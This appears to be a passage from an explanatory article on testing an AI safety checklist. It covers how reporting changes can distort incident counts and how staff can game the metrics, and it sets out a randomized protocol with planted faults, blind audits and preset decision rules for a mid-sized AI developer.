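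A new check can also increase recorded incidents while making systems safer. Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year and staff report 40 of them. A new checklist cuts incidents to 80 but also teaches staff how to report them, so they now report 60%, or 48. Recorded incidents have risen by a fifth, although real incidents have fallen by a fifth. If staff feared blame after signing the checklist, recorded incidents could instead fall while real incidents rose.

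The remedy is to look for harm the same way in both groups instead of waiting for reports. Auditors could examine a random sample of outputs from every launch without knowing whether the team had used the checklist. They could also compare their findings with staff reports to see whether the share of incidents that staff report has changed.

People may also change what the numbers mean. A team can reclassify a serious incident as minor, or split one large launch into five small ones so that a single defect affects one launch in five instead of the only launch. If staff learn which faults the company likes to plant, they can look for those and ignore the rest. The company can make this harder by defining a serious incident and a launch before the study starts, also counting incidents per million uses, and changing the planted faults regularly. It should not reward managers for the results,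 since the purpose is to test the checklist. Bonuses for good numbers would also encourage what Deng and colleagues call "symbolic compliance", in which companies adopt procedures to satisfy regulators without changing their work. They warn that some AI companies may already be drifting into it.

### A protocol for a mid-sized developer

A developer with 12 product teams and about 20 launches a month could test a new checklist in just under a year. The numbers below are a starting point, and a company with riskier products would need more careful audits.

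1. **Write the plan.** Before collecting any data, the company defines a serious defect, chooses the detection rate for planted faults as its primary outcome, and states what result would make it keep or drop the checklist. It gives a dated copy to someone outside the company.
2. **Measure the starting point.** For two months, all the teams work as usual. They make forecasts for each launch, and the company measures how many planted faults they find.
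3. **Assign the teams.** The company pairs teams with similar products and early results, then tosses a coin within each pair. One team gets the new checklist and the other gets a dummy of equal length, for six months. All the existing safety checks stay in place.
4. **Record confidence.** The product manager and the lead engineer each write a private forecast before and after the checklist.
5. **Plant the faults.** Someone outside the teams plants two faults in a review copy of each launch and keeps a sealed list of them. An automatic block prevents anyone from releasing that copy.
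6. **Watch some of the work.** An observer attends one in five checklist sessions, chosen at random, and compares the completed forms with what the teams did.
7. **Audit the released systems.** For 90 days after each release, auditors who don't know which checklist the team used examine the same number of random outputs from every launch. Two of them grade a shared sample independently to see how often they agree.
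8. **Compare the groups as assigned.** The company reports the detection rate, the forecasts, the defects, the false alarms and the hours spent, along with a range of uncertainty for each.

With 10 launches per team, each group would have 60 launches and 120 planted faults. If results within a team were modestly correlated, the study could probably detect a rise in the detection rate from 40% to about two thirds, but not to 50%. An effect on real defects would be much harder to detect. If 10% of launches normally had a real defect, even a checklist that eliminated them all might not produce a statistically significant result.

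The company should decide in advance how it will act on each combination of results:

| Planted faults found | Forecasts after the checklist | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly more | Close to the audited defect rate | Keep the checklist |
| Clearly more | Much lower than the audited defect rate | Keep it, and show staff how far off their forecasts were |
| No clear change | Much lower than the audited defect rate | Redesign or drop it, and keep other precautions in place |
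| No clear change | Close to the audited defect rate | Decide by its cost, or run a larger study |

Several developers could learn more by following the same protocol and pooling their results. Ten companies of this size would have 600 launches in each group, just about enough to detect a fall in the rate of serious defects from 10% to 5%. They would have to agree on what counts as a serious defect and share the results of launches that went badly.
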